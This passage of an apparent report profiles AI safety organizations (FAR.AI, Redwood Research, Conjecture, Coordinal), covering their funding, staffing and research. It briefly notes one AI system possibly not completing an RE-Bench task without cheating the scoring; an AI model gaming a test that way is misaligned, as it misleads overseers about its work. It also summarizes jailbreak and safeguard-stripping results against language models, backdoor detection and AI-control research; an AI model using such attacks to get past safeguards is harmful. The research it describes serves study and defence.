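The organization gradually moved from lending out engineers to running its own research programme. By December 2023, in *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it called itself an incubator and accelerator that would try a range of research directions and assign more people to those that did well. Its *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023) listed three directions: finding weaknesses in AI systems, teaching systems what people value, and testing models. Two months earlier, Gleave had raised the idea of an "agency model" for supporting safety researchers on Soroush Pour's podcast, according to the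 show notes for *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave*. This resembles the Fund's original aim, so he may have thought such support was still needed.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The July 2022 announcement mentioned KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, as a system the Fund's engineers might test for vulnerabilities. By November the technology press was reporting that they had found one.

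Gleave had worked on such attacks during his PhD. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Gleave and nine colleagues trained an attacking program by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker only had to beat that opponent, so it didn't need to become good at Go in general. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones, and KataGo did not recognize that the ring was in danger until it was too late. The paper reported that the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

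The attacker was otherwise a poor player, and human amateurs could beat it. People could also learn to exploit the flaw. In February 2023 the *Financial Times* and *The Times* reported that a man had used it to beat a top Go program.

The result made FAR.AI well known, partly because it was easy to explain. The paper won the best paper award at a machine learning safety workshop, and ICML, a leading conference, chose it for a talk, an honour given to the top 10% of accepted papers. The result showed that a system can be far better than people on average and still fail badly when someone searches for its weaknesses. This matters for AI safety because if one AI system supervises another, the supervised system may search for the supervisor's weaknesses.

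The paper also reflected well on the founding model. Its authors included two Berkeley professors, Russell and Sergey Levine, alongside people working for FAR.AI. Two of the FAR.AI authors, Tom Tseng and Kellin Pelrine, were still on its staff in July 2026.

In June 2024, FAR.AI reported on three attempts to fix the flaw: training KataGo on positions from the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and building a Go program with a different kind of neural network. According to the summary on FAR.AI's profile page *Adam Gleave*, these defences protected against known attacks, but newly trained attackers found other ways to win, so the original weakness was not a simple bug. The tests covered only Go, and the failure of three defences does not prove that no defence can work.

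FAR.AI has since used the same approach on language models. In December 2023 it found that further training on as few as 15 harmful examples could remove core safeguards from GPT-4. In 2025 its researchers attacked systems that pass requests and answers through several layers of filters. They defeated the layers one at a time and succeeded in 71% of attempts on catastrophic-risk scenarios, while conventional attacks always failed.

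These projects make FAR.AI's research look more focused than the word "portfolio" suggests. Of the 24 publications on Gleave's profile page, 11 are listed under robustness, the study of whether a system keeps working when someone tries to break it. The page covers only his own papers, but he sets the organization's research agenda.

### Offices, workshops and grants

FAR.AI had begun adding other work by 2023. On 2 October 2023, Ben Goldhaber announced FAR.Labs, a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI safety, according to the EA Forum's *FAR AI* page. FAR.Labs had 40 members by December. By then, FAR.AI's events had reached more than 160 machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy paid $166,500 towards one of these events, a two-day workshop held just before a major conference, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — Alignment Workshop*.

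The tax filing for 2024 shows how large these activities became. Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' filings, gives the following breakdown:

| Activity in 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $2,956,925 | 34% |
| Events and workshops | $1,957,949 | 23% |
| Grants to other researchers | $1,460,000 | 17% |
| Shared office | $1,142,509 | 13% |
| Management | $1,085,613 | 13% |

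The research line includes some support for outside researchers, so FAR.AI's own research took at most about a third of its spending. The workshops took place in the San Francisco Bay Area and Europe, and all the grant money went to Europe. The shared office had 40 to 50 members and hosted weekly seminars and a residency for new organizations. FAR.AI had also become a fiscal sponsor, less than two years after leaving its own. One of its best-paid employees in 2024 directed a project it sponsored.

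FAR.AI's services did not pay for its research. In 2024 it earned $429,091 from its work, while the shared office alone cost more than $1.1 million. Even if all of that income had come from desk rentals, the office would have needed a subsidy of more than $670,000.

But donors often gave money specifically for the services. In April 2024, Open Philanthropy approved $1.8 million over two years for events and outreach, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2024)*. Open Philanthropy had also continued to fund a version of the original agency model. Its *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* lists two later grants, of $645,750 and $2.4 million, for independent researchers whom Perez would mentor.

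Eight of Open Philanthropy's grants to FAR.AI between 2021 and 2024 totaled about $8.7 million. About 45% went to projects that Perez led or mentored, and 23% went to events and field-building. The remaining third was unrestricted general support. If FAR.AI had not offered services, its budget would have been smaller, and its research team probably not much larger.

According to its tax filing, FAR.AI spent more on research in 2024 than on everything in 2023, so it did not cut research to fund the services. The services may still have distracted the leaders, but the filing doesn't record how Gleave spent his time.

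FAR.AI also does paid work for AI companies, such as testing models before release. *We are committed to transparency* limits income from for-profit AI developers and charities acting for them to 10% of FAR.AI's total income. FAR.AI charges companies market rates where practical, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It can still sign confidentiality agreements, so outsiders may never learn what it found in an unreleased model. Its earned income from all sources was less than 2% of its total income in 2024, so the limit had not yet had much effect.

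### From $1.5 million to $24.3 million

For most of 2022 FAR.AI was a project of a fiscal sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund. Under this arrangement it could not hire employees directly, so it used contractors. It set up its own charity in October 2022, three months after its public launch, a step that took Apollo far longer.

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (new charity only) | $1,507,686 | very little |
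| 2023 | $8,076,314 | $2,800,898 |
| 2024 | $24,293,765 | $8,602,996 |

The 2022 income comes from 501c3 Lookup's *FAR AI INC*, which uses US tax records. That figure leaves out money the sponsor handled earlier that year. The new charity still had almost all its income at the end of December, so the sponsor must have paid most of the year's bills. Siviq gives the figures for 2023 and 2024. The $24.3 million that people quote for 2024 is the figure FAR.AI reported to the tax authorities.

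That figure makes FAR.AI look richer than it was. American charities generally record a firm multi-year grant as income in the year the donor promises it. In April 2024, for example, Open Philanthropy approved $2.16 million in general support over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*. At the end of 2024, donors also restricted how or when FAR.AI could spend about two-thirds of its net assets.

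These conditions make its runway hard to state as one number. It held $19.4 million in savings, enough for 27 months at its 2024 rate of spending. Its unrestricted net assets, about $7.7 million, would have lasted less than 11 months. The actual runway was somewhere in between, because money reserved for a workshop still covers that workshop's expenses. By the stricter measure, FAR.AI was only slightly more secure than Apollo, which had about nine months.

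The number of FAR.AI's funders is just as easy to misread. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which compiles the filings of American grantmakers, lists 14 funders that gave $31.5 million between 2022 and 2025. About 80% of the money came through National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both hold accounts from which other donors recommend grants, and the filings do not name those donors, so one donor can appear on the list under two names. Open Philanthropy, for example, seems to have been the source of the $625,000 that Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave FAR.AI in 2022, because it recommended a grant of exactly that sum in December of that year.

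A single payment may also explain most of the jump in 2024. Grantable lists $14.4 million from National Philanthropic Trust under 2025, but funders' accounting years do not always follow the calendar. Adding that payment to the $8.2 million in grants that Grantable lists for 2024 gives $22.6 million, close to the $23.3 million in contributions that FAR.AI reported for that year. If the payment belongs to 2024, about 60% of FAR.AI's income that year came through National Philanthropic Trust, possibly from one donor.

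FAR.AI announced commitments of over $30 million for 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters but not the amount from each. They are Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a policy research group at Georgetown University) and the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, supports the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI's transparency policy does not mention whether money from that fund counts towards its 10% limit.

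The five named funders suggest a broader funding base than FAR.AI had in 2021, when Open Philanthropy was paying for Perez's engineers. But without the amounts, outsiders can't tell how much losing one of them would hurt FAR.AI.

### When the managers arrived

In July 2022, FAR.AI was still looking for its first operations employee, whereas Apollo had an experienced chief operating officer almost from the start. FAR.AI's leaders and other staff had been sharing recruitment, accounts and purchasing. The job was advertised with earlier operations experience as helpful but not necessary, and with a contract that either side could end with 30 days' notice.

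At the end of 2023 FAR.AI had 12 full-time staff, twice as many as at its launch. Apollo doubled its staff in about half the time. Goldhaber was running the shared office by the end of 2023 and was still its director in 2024. The filing for 2024 lists six people who earned more than $100,000 from FAR.AI that year: Gleave, Berzins, Goldhaber, the director of the sponsored project, and two researchers.

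By July 2026 FAR.AI had many more managers. *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* listed Boston Nyer as chief operating officer, Edward Yee as chief growth officer, Taylor Boyle as head of finance and Jenn Thom as head of engineering. None of the four was among the six people in the 2024 filing, so they probably joined late that year or afterwards, unless they had worked part-time or through another company. Their titles don't prove that they were experienced, but FAR.AI seems to have relied on Gleave and Berzins for senior management in its first two years, and it added most of the other executives after it had become well known and well funded.

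FAR.AI also had little formal advice. The 2022 advertisement named three advisors, Emmons, Gleave and Perez, who were all leading the organization. In 2026 the staff page listed one advisor, Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Berkeley centre for AI safety that Russell founded. The board had three voting members in 2024: Gleave and two others who each gave about an hour a week. Gleave may have needed a formal advisor less than most founders did, because Russell was his doctoral supervisor.

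In January 2026 FAR.AI said it would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. By July it had 43 staff, 20 of them technical. If all 20 count as researchers, which is generous because they include a project manager, it had made about a third of the planned increase in half the time. It also planned a technical governance team, places for more than 20 research fellows a year, and a third annual workshop.

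### Is it spread too thin?

The strongest case against FAR.AI's breadth comes from its own accounts. It published 13 papers in its first 17 months and 12 in 2024, an increase of about a third in its yearly rate, while its total spending roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024. A donor who cared only about research could fairly ask what the rest of the money achieved. Reaching 160 researchers is also weaker evidence of impact than finding a flaw in a superhuman system, because attending a workshop may not change what a researcher does next.

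Paper counts are a crude measure, and most of the extra money may not have gone to research. Some of the workshops may also have persuaded people to take up safety research, in which case the resulting work would appear in other organizations' papers. FAR.AI has not published anything that would show whether either is true.

FAR.AI argues that nobody knows in advance which research will matter, so it is better to try several directions and expand the successful ones than to bet on one. The Go project supports this argument. The 2022 announcement listed it as one of several topics, alongside learning from human feedback and training language models, and there was little reason to expect it to become the best known.

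The argument works only if FAR.AI is willing to stop some of its work, and there is some sign of this in its research. No paper on Gleave's profile page since April 2024 has focused on reward functions, a main subject of his early work, while papers on attacks against language models' safeguards have multiplied. There is less sign of this outside research. FAR.AI was still running the shared office and the workshops in 2026, and its plans for the new money included expanding the workshops.

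## Redwood Research and Conjecture: starting with millions

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Conjecture, a company in London, both started in 2021 and soon had several times as much money as Apollo Research would raise at its launch. Apollo told its donors in 2023 that Redwood had begun with $10 million and received another $10 million after a year. Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from venture capitalists. Despite this early money, each changed its research agenda and lost many of its researchers within about two years.

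Much of the public information about those two years comes from two long critiques in a 2023 series, *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*. The series was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that has supplied much of the field's money and staff. Its anonymous authors, who signed as Omega, wrote only about organizations that had received more than $10 million a year, so it includes no small organizations for comparison.

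One response, *Against anonymous hit pieces*, accepted that anonymity can protect whistleblowers but argued that anonymous criticism is easy to abuse and that people accused of poor research should be able to face their accuser. Omega showed drafts to both organizations before publishing, and Redwood sent corrections. The figures for grants and staff are therefore more reliable than the claims that rest on private conversations.

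### Who started Redwood

Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, had a doctorate in physics and had published some machine learning papers while earning it. Its chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris, had worked for three years as a software engineer and two as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organization whose work had little in common with modern machine learning. Shlegeris fits the definition of an early-career founder, but Thomas is a less certain case because his doctorate was in another field.

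Neither founder had run a machine learning lab, and the most experienced machine learning researcher on the staff had spent four years at OpenAI. The critics compared that to the experience of a new PhD graduate. At least one reader thought the comparison undervalued those four years.

Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor whose lab had tried out FAR.AI's engineers, also advised Redwood. He considered Shlegeris equal to a research scientist at a top university, weaker than most at running experiments but very strong on ideas. Some of the critics thought better of Shlegeris after reading this assessment.

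Redwood began with plenty of money and senior support, but without an experienced machine learning researcher in charge. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, sat on its board and had proposed one of its first projects. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, praised the team at its launch as competent in software engineering and in managing engineers.

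### The first project

Redwood's first large project used adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. Redwood wanted a language model that would never write a passage in which someone gets hurt, whatever the prompt. In September 2022, its staff wrote that they had fallen well short of this goal. They could still find failures just by sampling prompts at random.

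The critics thought Redwood should have expected this. Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend image classifiers against deliberate attacks. On one standard test, even the best-defended classifier was still wrong more than half the time when an attacker made barely visible changes to a picture. Redwood had set itself the harder task of resisting any input at all. The critics believed that reading more of the earlier research and talking to specialists would have saved the team considerable time and money, or given it a new idea.

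Steinhardt disagreed with part of this. He said that anyone can call an ambitious project doomed once it has failed, and that people had advised him against several of his own most successful projects. He liked the problem Redwood had chosen but not its approach. The team had tried to do two hard things at once: withstand any input, and use a definition of failure that depended on human judgement. Because the team cared mainly about the first, he thought it should have started with the simplest version of that.

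Redwood did try simpler versions after publishing its first paper, with Steinhardt advising. It gave up after several months, but he thought it should have done so after one or two. He attributed some of the delay to unfamiliarity with earlier research, including a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem. Although he defended the project, he agreed with the critics that inexperience had slowed it.

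The project still succeeded by academic standards, because NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper, but Redwood had been aiming for more than a publication.

### Losing faith in interpretability

Redwood then put much of its effort into interpretability. One team traced how a small language model identifies which person in a sentence is receiving something, and another leading conference accepted the team's paper. A second team developed causal scrubbing, a way of scoring how well a proposed explanation accounts for a model's behavior.

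In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, say that Redwood applied the method to explanations researchers had published over the years, and most did much worse than expected. Greenblatt had meanwhile been studying how very small models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked this question because it was important for the model, whereas other researchers tended to pick behaviour that looked easy to explain. He found many overlapping rules of thumb and no simple way to write them down. Redwood never published most of this work.

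Redwood's REMIX programme temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people to apply its interpretability methods. In about December 2022, Shlegeris spent a week's break in the programme asking himself whether this kind of interpretability was worth the effort, and became more and more doubtful. Greenblatt recalled that Redwood's researchers had become much more pessimistic about the methods even before REMIX began.

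The critics, who did not have this account, had noticed the same problem from outside. They reported that many REMIX projects lacked proper mentoring and that Redwood planned to drop the agenda within six months. They asked whether the programme could have been worthwhile even on optimistic assumptions.

Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should not have worked on interpretability at all. He wishes it had spent the time on how quickly AI might advance and what a plan for making it safe should contain. He believes this would have led Redwood sooner to its very different later work.

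It is unclear whether a senior specialist would have prevented the mistake. Greenblatt said that the published research had led Redwood to overestimate how well anyone understood these models, and a specialist trained on the same research might have done the same. Someone with more experience could more easily have stopped Redwood from expanding the work before testing the idea behind it.

Redwood spent the first half of 2023 looking for problems where examining a model's internals would work better than studying its behaviour alone. In one project it tried to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, while the model was running. Its complicated methods worked less well than simple ones, and the team was slow to notice. Shlegeris thought the general approach was an improvement but the test problems had become too strange and abstract.

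### What $20 million paid for

By March 2023, Redwood had received a little over $21 million, almost all of it from Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $1.27 million. About a third of the total paid for Constellation, an office of roughly 30,000 square feet that Redwood ran for its own staff and several other organizations, including Open Philanthropy. That left about $14 million for Redwood's own work over two years.

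Redwood had between 6 and 15 researchers during that time. The peak of 15, or 20 with interns, included people on trial. By March 2023 it had about ten, and roughly ten people had left through resignations and several rounds of layoffs. The critics said that several people had lost their jobs because of each of two major changes of direction. They also reported that some candidates had worked on trial for months, in one case four, before learning whether they had a permanent place.

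About $6.6 million of Redwood's 2022 grant went to its own operations. At Apollo's estimate of $200,000 a person, that would have paid for 33 people for a year, more than twice as many researchers as Redwood ever had. Some of the money covered operations staff, computing and training programmes, and Bay Area salaries are high. Even so, the number of researchers seems to have depended more on whom Redwood could find and supervise than on its budget.

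The critics later estimated that Redwood could have produced the same research for $4 million to $8 million over the two years. They thought 25 to 30 percent of the $14 million it spent, or roughly $3.5 million to $4.2 million, had gone to expanding projects before it had an agenda it was confident in. They estimated that hiring a senior machine learning researcher would have cost only $200,000 to $300,000 a year. These are outsiders' guesses, but they suggest a remedy that Redwood could easily have afforded.

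One reader objected that telling Redwood to hire senior researchers was not much help, because they were among the scarcest people in the field. The critics had also pointed out that Redwood had let some of its more experienced machine learning staff go. The same reader answered that employers learn a great deal about people after hiring them, so these dismissals were weak evidence of a bias against experience.

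The critics also compared Redwood with the Berkeley centre that Stuart Russell founded, which received about $3 million a year. They said Redwood had 3.5 times the centre's funding but had not produced 3.5 times as much. Leaving out the shared office lowers the funding ratio to a little over two. The critics also acknowledged that only about half of the centre's researchers worked on catastrophic risks from AI, which made the two groups similar in size for this purpose.

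They also compared Redwood's best paper with one done mainly by two independent researchers. One of the two, Neel Nanda, called the argument "poor and somewhat unfair", although it favored his own work. He thought causal scrubbing was about as good as Redwood's best paper and had influenced other interpretability teams. Comparing the best independent work with Redwood's total budget also leaves out what donors spent on all the independent projects that failed.

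Redwood's training programmes brought recruits to both Redwood and METR, a benefit that a count of papers would miss. An early employee of METR said the programmes had been the organization's biggest source of recruits, supplying three employees and two people on work trials. She said she was a close friend of people at Redwood, but she was describing her own organization's hiring. Greenblatt came to Redwood through a training programme, where he started by writing teaching material and helping with classes.

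### Redwood's reply and its later work

Thomas accepted much of the criticism but disagreed with other parts. He said that Redwood was producing too little research, largely because of its organizational structure and weak management. He wanted a more stable team that could produce more without burning out. He added that most of Redwood's value would come from futures in which it produced more research per dollar than it had so far.

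The critics noted that Thomas also considered the early expansion a mistake, and that two people at Open Philanthropy had raised the subject of growth with Redwood. They acknowledged that fast growth had looked more reasonable before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Until then, many people believed the field had more money than it could use.

FTX's charitable fund had promised Redwood $6.6 million that never arrived. This was about as much as Redwood's own operations had received from its 2022 grant. Losing a year's budget could have closed an organization with less money in hand, but Redwood still had Open Philanthropy's money. Its early wealth probably helped it survive its mistakes.

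Redwood was also unusually close to its main funder, Open Philanthropy. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and many Open Philanthropy staff worked in Redwood's building. The critics worried that this made it harder for the funder to judge Redwood impartially. They also worried that Redwood had little reason to publish, because Open Philanthropy could already see its unpublished work. A reader replied that funders often take board seats and that this is good practice. Both points may be right, since a funder on the board can catch problems early but may also be slow to withdraw support.

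Redwood is durable by the definition used here. Shlegeris edited the podcast with Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic released in 2025, so he and Greenblatt were still at Redwood at least four years after its founding. Redwood has become best known for research on how developers can safely use AI systems that might be working against them. This work is much closer to the planning Shlegeris wishes Redwood had done earlier than to its first two agendas. Greenblatt still had ideas for interpretability, including reading future models' reasoning when it is no longer in English, but he wanted methods that didn't require explaining every small step inside a model.

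### Conjecture's founders and investors

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in late 2021. Leahy, the chief executive, had a computer science degree and two years of professional experience in machine learning. He and Black had helped found EleutherAI, an online research collective that built and released large language models. Leahy is a borderline early-career founder because he had led a research group, though it was loosely organized and had no payroll. EleutherAI's lack of organization was one reason he and Black started a company.

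Alfour had far more management experience. He had been chief executive of Marigold, a Tezos cryptocurrency software company with over 30 staff. Conjecture's chief of staff had worked on staffing and team culture at McKinsey and Meta. So Conjecture had experienced managers early on, in line with the fourth explanation, but nobody with a long record in alignment research. Omega later said that this criticism was about the team's lack of a senior technical expert, rather than about Leahy in particular.

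Conjecture's investors included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Conjecture had chosen to be a company because it believed it could raise money quickly that way and still be free to expand its alignment research.

Conjecture's team grew from 4 people in late 2021 to at least 22 by mid-2023, and most of them joined in 2022. At $200,000 per person per year, $10 million would pay 22 people for about 27 months. Conjecture used its own language models, which may have raised its costs. It had also planned to keep growing, so it needed more money.

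### Several agendas in eighteen months

From March to November 2022, Conjecture worked on interpretability, theories of how language models behave, and how to do alignment research. It also ran Refine, an incubator for people developing new research agendas, which according to its organizer did not achieve its goals. Leahy spent much of his time talking to policymakers and journalists. Conjecture was also the London fiscal sponsor of two training programmes, MATS and ARENA. This was a lot for a company in its first year, and its founders were still learning how to run a research organization.

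In November 2022, Conjecture replaced its first research agenda with cognitive emulation, an attempt to build AI systems with limited abilities that reason in recognizably human ways. Many of its interpretability researchers left after the change, including Lee Sharkey, who joined Apollo's founding team. Two people who wrote together as janus also left in late 2022. Their theory of language models as simulators of many different characters was one of Conjecture's most popular works.

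The critics considered most of Conjecture's public research weak and doubted that all of it combined would make an acceptable workshop paper, which has to meet a lower standard than a main conference paper. They found that many posts did not make their assumptions clear or test their ideas properly. Conjecture had already called its output weak in a review of its own work, but it thought it had spent too much effort making its posts clear and polished, while the critics found many of them hard to follow.

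At least one of those projects has a better record than its critics suggested. Sharkey was the lead author of Conjecture's early report on sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that help researchers separate the concepts inside a larger one. Tristan Hume linked to this report when he praised Sharkey's influence on Anthropic's research in a comment on Apollo Research's application. The critics published their assessment about six months after the work appeared, which was too early to judge how useful it would be. By the time it proved useful, Conjecture had lost the agenda and the person who had led the project.

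A reader defended Conjecture on similar grounds, pointing out that it worked in projects of about two weeks and deliberately published preliminary results. An organization that tries many risky ideas will have little to show until one succeeds. Another reader asked how funders were supposed to choose among such organizations if they could not look at results. The critics said they liked this approach too, but that $10 million and a team of twenty was a lot to support on speculation alone.

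### Products and research

Early in 2023 Conjecture released Verbalize, which turns speech into text. The critics estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products. They thought Verbalize was easy to use but no more powerful than free alternatives, though they knew of no detailed comparison.

The critics traced Conjecture's dependence on products to its fundraising. Conjecture had tried to raise a second large sum from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, so that it could concentrate on alignment research. Most of that money never came, and Conjecture turned further towards ordinary venture capital. Its growth slowed in 2023, which the critics thought was mainly because it hadn't raised enough money.

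The critics feared that if Conjecture found a good product, a competitor could copy it using a more powerful model. Conjecture would then have to train more powerful models, adding to the competition it wanted to slow down, or buy access from the companies it was criticizing. The critics accepted that Conjecture might avoid this problem, for example with a product that was hard to copy, but they did not think Verbalize would do so.

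The reader who had defended Conjecture's research thought its investors understood its purpose and might be content with a company that worked mostly on safety. This reader had asked current or former employees but not the investors. Others thought it reasonable to assume that venture capitalists wanted a profit.

Conjecture's structure offered little protection if the two aims conflicted. The founders held most of the votes, and investors owned about a third of the company. A strict secrecy policy kept projects separate, with only Leahy able to see all of them, and he or the owners could change it. The critics recommended giving voting control to an outside board if the company's value passed a set level or if very powerful AI seemed close. When Apollo later became a company, it had some protection of this kind from the start, because it reserved board seats for mission directors before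 selling a commercial product.

The critics also wanted Conjecture to stop hiring junior staff until it had a research direction that people outside the company found promising. They compared it to a start-up that expands before it has a product anyone wants. They thought research was even harder to expand than an ordinary start-up, because researchers take longer to learn whether they are on the right track. A larger team also has more people with a reason to defend a project that should end.

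Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It said the critics had focused on old strategies and used private discussions with possible funders in August 2022. The critics replied that more than 90% of their post came from public information and their own impressions, and they removed some details. Conjecture agreed that its research had been weak, but thought some of the hostility came from its opposition to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which many people in the field had supported. It proposed a standard set of questions for every AI organization to answer about its plans, and offered to debate its critics in public.

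At the time of this exchange in June 2023, Conjecture was still operating, but at about eighteen months old it was too young to count as durable, despite the money it had raised. Redwood had a sympathetic funder that gave it a second $10 million after a year. Conjecture had to persuade new investors, and its research had not yet given them much reason to invest.

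## Coordinal: a closure in 2026

Coordinal Research tried to build software to automate AI safety research. It started in early 2025, raised $125,000 (about a twentieth of Apollo Research's early funding), and stopped work in spring 2026. Ronak Mehta, one of its two founders, then published a detailed account of what had gone wrong. He was open about his own mistakes, but he said little about why he had parted from his co-founders, and he showed them the text before publishing it. Disagreements between the founders may therefore have mattered more than his account suggests.

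### Who founded it and what they planned

Mehta had a PhD in machine learning and computer science from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. His dissertation was on efficient ways to find which parts of a model or its data matter most. He had worked for a year as a research engineer at a language-model start-up and spent part of 2024 at MATS, working on AI systems whose safety can be proved mathematically. He then joined Catalyze Impact, an incubator that helps people find co-founders for AI safety organizations.

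There he met Jacques Thibodeau, who had a master's degree in physics and had been a data scientist at the Canada Energy Regulator before starting AI safety research in January 2022. Thibodeau had also been through MATS. Both founders were early in their careers. Mehta was a recent graduate, Thibodeau had been doing research for about three years, and neither seems to have led a research organization before.

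The founders wanted researchers to be able to make requests such as "repeat this paper's result with one change". The software would set up a computer for the job, read the background, write the code, run the experiments and return a report, with a record of its steps for a person to check. A second tool, called Seed, would help researchers turn a rough idea into a detailed plan and some starting code. The founders had also collected more than 400 open questions in AI safety for the software to work on.

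Coordinal reasoned that AI companies were already automating their own research and that safety research would fall behind if it didn't do the same. It accepted the risk of being too early but preferred that to being too late. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* also argued that using AI for safety work should be a priority "today already".

In its application on Manifund, Coordinal listed four ways it could fail: AI models might not be good enough, computing might cost too much, researchers might not trust the tools, or the tools might help people build more powerful AI. It did not mention that AI companies might build the same tools, or that the founders might split up.

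### Donations that became an investment

Coordinal told donors that computing would be its main expense, at roughly $100 for a reasonably sized research task. It was confident that it could show enough within three months to win over larger funders.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists $10,000 from Ryan Kidd and $5,000 from Austin Chen in April 2025. Mehta's account on the site also shows gifts of $25,000 at about that time and $85,000 about three months later. The $85,000 was more than two-thirds of everything Coordinal raised. Much of the money seems to have come from a funder who had turned both founders down at the incubator. Someone at a shared office put the founders back in touch with the funder, and Mehta spent about three hours writing the email that changed the funder's mind.

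Mehta and Thibodeau spent much of the first half of 2025 applying to larger funders (Open Philanthropy, SFF, the Foresight Institute and ARIA, a British government research agency) but won no grants. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected them because they had applied as a company, which it could not fund. Thibodeau said they had told the fund two weeks earlier that they were becoming a nonprofit, but it was too late to change the application. The fund invited them to reapply in a later round.

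Within a few months, Coordinal had decided to become a company after all. Thibodeau had discussed the choice in *What makes an AI startup net positive for safety*, and hoped that a company could bring new money into the field. Mehta eventually got tired of the question and spent a day registering the company. Mehta then told the Manifund donors that their gifts had become an investment, under a contract that promises shares if the company later sells some. If anyone bought Coordinal, Manifund would return the proceeds to the donors' accounts in proportion to their gifts.

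### Changes of partner and of plan

Mehta worked with three co-founders in little more than a year. He and the first, whom he had met at the incubator, separated in January 2025. He then worked with Thibodeau until October, and with a man he calls Leo from November until late January 2026. Mehta described all three separations as friendly, but the last two took time and money to settle because the founders had to sort out who owned the company and its software.

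The plan kept changing too. Over the summer of 2025, the founders taught workshops at MATS on using Claude Code, but Mehta thought these were not very successful. In August they began building two products at once. Thibodeau worked on tools to help researchers, and Mehta worked on full automation. In September they joined a start-up accelerator and switched to a third idea, software for supervising AI agents.

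The third idea was close to Watcher, a product that Apollo Research announced four months later along with a round of investment. Mehta concluded from the accelerator that investors mostly want safety companies to sell security software, and Apollo's experience fits that. But Apollo had a well-known research team and AI companies as customers, so Coordinal might not have raised money even if it had persisted. After Thibodeau left, Mehta gave up on commercial products and went back to the research platform.

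### The last push

In early 2026, Mehta set out to finish an app that anyone could use and to get a leading score on RE-Bench. He hoped that doing both would persuade Coefficient Giving to fund him.

RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks published by METR. In one of them, an AI system has to make a program for training a language model run faster. The scoring puts the different tasks on a single scale:

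normalized score = (system's result − starting result) ÷ (reference result − starting result)

A system that improves nothing scores 0, and one that matches the human reference solution scores 1.

Over a month, Mehta's average, excluding outliers, rose from 0.547 to 1.624. He spent about $30,000 on computing, running the full set about 17 times and single tasks about 77 times. He used the same model throughout, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, so the gain came from the software he had built around it. Some of the gain came from fixing early versions of that software, which had trouble communicating with the test.

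Scores on the seven tasks varied widely around the average. Three ended well above the reference solution. If the other four averaged 1, those three must have averaged about 2.5. Mehta judged that the system had completed six of the tasks without cheating the scoring, but had not done so reliably on the seventh. He had also repeatedly adjusted his software against the same tasks, so it might do worse on new ones.

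Still, the score compares well with Google DeepMind's results. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports an average of 1.27 for that model, released the same month, and 1.04 for its predecessor. The set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough. Mehta thought newer models already matched or beat his result.

The app went much worse. When Mehta showed it to a friend in mid-February, the friend couldn't work out how to use it. The app could take a pasted document, start the necessary computers and begin a research project, but it had too many settings and no instructions, and it was unclear how large a project to ask for. This was only one person's experience, but nobody else seems to have been using the app either. Mehta, by then working alone and burned out, decided to stop unless someone funded him.

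Coefficient Giving was still interested, but in a narrower project, and asked for a budget for an organization that would automatically repeat published research. Mehta requested $1 million for a year to cover three engineers or researchers, the equivalent of two full-time contractors, a half-time chief operating officer and $250,000 of computing. In April, about four months after their talks began, Coefficient Giving declined because Mehta did not have enough research experience. Its spending on AI safety was growing quickly, so a lack of money was probably not the reason.

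Mehta did not dissolve the company and may use it again. But it has no staff doing the work and no successor, so it counts as closed.

### What the score was worth

The RE-Bench result showed that Mehta could get far more out of an existing model by improving the software around it. But RE-Bench tests ordinary machine-learning engineering, so the result did not show that the software could do useful safety research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses the benchmark to check whether a model is close to being able to speed up or automate AI research, which the company treats as a possible danger. A safety funder could have been impressed by the score and still been unsure whether the software would help safety researchers or developers of more capable AI.

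Mehta sent the results to METR, the group most likely to care about them, but got no clear response and did not press for one. They had talked about working together, and METR pointed him to its open jobs. He applied but did not get past the work trial. He took on contract work building automation tools, so the skills he had gained had some value to employers, even though the score had not brought him a user or a grant.

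The result would probably have been more valuable a year earlier. Mehta thought he should have run these experiments six to ten months sooner and ignored the platform. The model he used already existed in the summer of 2025, and he had the money by then. The software might have needed longer to mature, but even a somewhat lower score could have stood out then. Timaeus started with only slightly more money, but it planned a six-month test of one mathematical idea about how neural networks learn.

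### Testing the founder's lessons

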